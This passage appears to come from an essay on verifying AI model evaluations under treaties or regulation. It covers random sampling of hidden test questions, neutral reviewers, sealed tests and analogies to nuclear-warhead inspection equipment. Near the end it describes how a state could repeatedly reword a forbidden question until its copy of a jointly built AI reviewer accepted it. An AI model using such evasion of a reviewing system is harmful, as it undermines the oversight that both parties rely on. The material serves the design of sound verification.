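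The specification must also define what the test may not contain. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz suggests a rule for arms-control equipment that would also work here. The two sides write a complete list of agreed functions, and anything not on it is forbidden.

Someone still has to compare the hidden questions with the specification. Trask and colleagues don't describe Google, or anyone acting for it, checking that the prompts in the Gemini test kept to the agreed subjects.

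### Opening a random sample

The two sides can make this comparison on a sample. The inspector commits to all 1,000 questions, a joint coin toss selects some of them, and the inspector shows those to the developer. If 20 of the 1,000 break the agreement, the chance that $k$ opened questions include none of the 20 is

$$\frac{\binom{980}{k}}{\binom{1000}{k}}.$$

This falls below 5% when $k$ reaches 138, so the inspector has to open 138 questions, or 13.8% of the test set, to find a 2% violation with 95% confidence. The formula for sampling a very large record would give 149. The number is lower here because each time the inspector opens a question that isn't bad, the bad ones make up a larger share of those left.

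| Questions that break the agreement | Questions to open | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 138 | 13.8% |
| 10 | 258 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% |

The remaining 862 questions measure the model almost as well as 1,000 would. For a score of 80%, the margin of error grows only from 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. The main drawback is that specialists have to write 138 replacements, while the developer gains 138 genuine examples to practise on. With a larger test set, the inspector opens a smaller share of the questions but no fewer of them. Out of 10,000 questions, it would have to open 148 to find a 2% violation, which is only 1.5% of the set.

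If five developers each wanted their own sample, the separate draws would use up about two-thirds of the 1,000 questions. A single draw could serve all five if each contributed a random number to the coin toss.

Sampling is a poor defence against a single planted question, which a sample of 138 questions would include only 13.8% of the time. Limiting the test's output works better in that case, because one question can't reveal much if the test reports only a total. Sampling is more useful when many of the questions fall outside the test's subject, so a developer has good reason to ask for both sampling and a limit on output.

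The inspector could also reveal the sample after the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for PeerBench, a testing platform with many contributors. Contributors publish hashes of their questions and answers in advance, and later reveal a random subset so that others can check it. The platform also retires a fixed share of its questions every round. An inspector that would retire about a seventh of its questions anyway could choose them at random and use them as the sample, without giving up any more questions. But the developer would discover a violation only after its model had answered, so the agreement would need a penalty for the inspector.

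### Relying on a reviewer, or on later disclosure

A neutral reviewer could read all 1,000 questions and tell the developer only whether the questions comply. This would catch even a single planted question and keep the others usable, since the developer would not see them. Bucknall and colleagues propose an intermediary that can see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. They expect this to be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased.

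The inspector has to show its entire test to another organisation, whose staff may later apply for jobs with a developer, as the American accounting regulator's inspectors did with a firm it regulated. The inspector can reduce the risk of a leak by having the reviewer read the questions at the inspector's offices and take no copies.

If developers relied on an accreditation body to approve inspectors, inspectors would not need to reveal as much about each test. Bucknall and colleagues see an early form of this in the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Accreditation is especially useful for addressing the developer's worry about security, since reading the questions would not show how the inspector stores the answers. It is weaker evidence that the questions are good, because an inspector with good procedures can still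 write a bad test.

A sealed test gives the developer full disclosure, but only after the test is over. In Cruz and Aji's exam, the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted questions before they evaluate any model, and release everything after scoring. Developers can then read every question and use the hash to confirm that nobody changed the set.

The organisers can't reuse questions once they publish them, so they need a new test set for every exam. An inspector that waited two years to publish its questions could use them on many models, but a developer would then wait two years to learn that a question had extracted a trade secret. Some questions about weapons should never become public, so the inspector could show those only to a reviewer.

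### How arms control inspectors share equipment

Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict over equipment. An instrument that can confirm that a warhead is genuine may also record secrets about its design. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two countries describe one response, an "information barrier" that they began developing together in 2007. It measures the gamma radiation from a plutonium sample, but shows only whether the ratio of two isotopes is above an agreed threshold. As *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out, the two sides then have to establish that they can trust the barrier.

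When a warhead is inspected, the country that owns it, known as the host, must check that the inspection equipment is safe and will not reveal secrets. The inspector must check that the equipment gives true readings and that the host has not tampered with it. Arms-control specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Each side wants to examine the equipment last and in private, because the other could alter it afterwards. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) propose a way to satisfy both sides in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*.

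The two sides design the equipment together and build several identical copies. The host examines all of them in private. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and test however it likes. The host has therefore certified whichever copy the inspector uses, and the inspector can judge that copy by testing an identical one.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the host has secretly altered five. The deception works only if the inspector picks an altered copy for the measurement and takes home an unaltered one, which has a 28% chance. Altering more or fewer copies would lower the host's odds. If the inspector takes three copies home, the host's best chance is 13%. These figures assume that a laboratory would notice the alteration, and that nobody can swap the copies after the draw. MacArthur and colleagues warn that guarding all the copies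 could be cumbersome and expensive.

The same idea can protect the host from equipment the inspector built. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that the inspector supply several copies and let the host take apart all but two, which the two sides then use interchangeably. If the inspector had hidden a transmitter in one of ten copies, the host would have an 80% chance of finding it.

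Countries have tried parts of this in exercises. In 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site that stood in for a weapons facility. The hosts insisted on supplying and operating the equipment themselves, but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to a UK government presentation (2012).

Actual treaties have required much less. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia. Inspectors had to send copies of their equipment 30 days ahead, and the host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling the equipment the inspectors planned to use. The treaty allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Vavrek and colleagues still regard authentication as an unsolved problem.

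They propose that the inspector run the detector through a secret random series of settings before handing it to the host, and repeat the series when the detector comes back. If the results differ by more than chance allows, someone has probably tampered with it. The method detected both kinds of tampering they simulated, including one by a host who knew when the measurement would take place. A host can easily accept this secret because the inspector tests only the detector, using a small radioactive source, with no warhead present. But in an AI inspection, the hidden questions go to the model whose secrets the developer wants to protect.

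### Where the comparison breaks down

Random selection works for detectors because they are identical, so taking one apart shows what is in the others and leaves them fit for use. It would not work with two identical test sets, because showing the developer one would reveal the questions in the other. The questions within a test set all differ, so showing the developer 138 of 1,000 gives only statistical evidence about the remaining 862.

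Joint design fails for a related reason. MacArthur and colleagues would not let either side put a "black box" into the equipment, meaning any part that the other side does not fully understand, and in their slides they also rule out secret keys. A host that knows every detail of the detector still can't turn a fake warhead into a real one, though it may look for other ways to fool the measurement. But a developer that knows the test questions can retrain its model to answer them as it likes, so an AI test set has to be a black box of the kind these rules forbid.

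The method does suit the software and hardware used to run the test. The two sides could jointly write the program that runs the test and buy ten identical servers. The developer would examine all ten, and the inspector would then choose one for the test and others to take apart. This would help settle who examines the hardware last, and only the questions would remain hidden from the developer.

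### When no third party will do

Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine a treaty between the United States and China. Neither country would likely let an outsider read its test questions or approve its inspectors, so the treaty might have neither a neutral reviewer nor an accreditation body. There is a precedent for doing without both, since the United States and the Soviet Union, as Baker and colleagues note, checked each other's compliance with nuclear agreements directly.

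Rival states have an advantage over a company facing a regulator because they inspect each other. MacArthur and colleagues expect this to restrain a host from abusing its position, since it will soon be the inspector. It should also restrain an inspector from slipping in forbidden questions. But their procedure assumes both sides are committed to the agreement. Norway and the United Kingdom set a harder standard, arguing that verification must produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other.

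Limits on output become more important in this setting. Baker and colleagues suggest using a computing cluster that both sides can confirm is secure, and that takes in a great deal of information but releases only a small result. Sampling also becomes riskier. A question about biological weapons may reveal what the inspecting state knows about them, so opening 138 such questions could give a rival some of that knowledge as well as practice material.

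Scher and Thiergart's most ambitious idea is an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both states build together and trust to work with their secrets. They would use it for tests that involve repeated experiments and further training. A similar system could also act as the neutral reviewer, reading every hidden question before it reaches the model and rejecting any that the treaty does not allow. In 2024 they thought systems that could handle secrets this way might be one to four years away. They warned that a system capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist deliberate manipulation.

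Today's models could probably do the reading, but a state that helped build the system and has its own copy may have little trouble fooling it. That state could privately reword a forbidden question until its copy accepted it, much as a developer with a stolen detector can try disguises until one passes. The developer's state would still need a strict limit on output, so that any forbidden question that got through could reveal very little.
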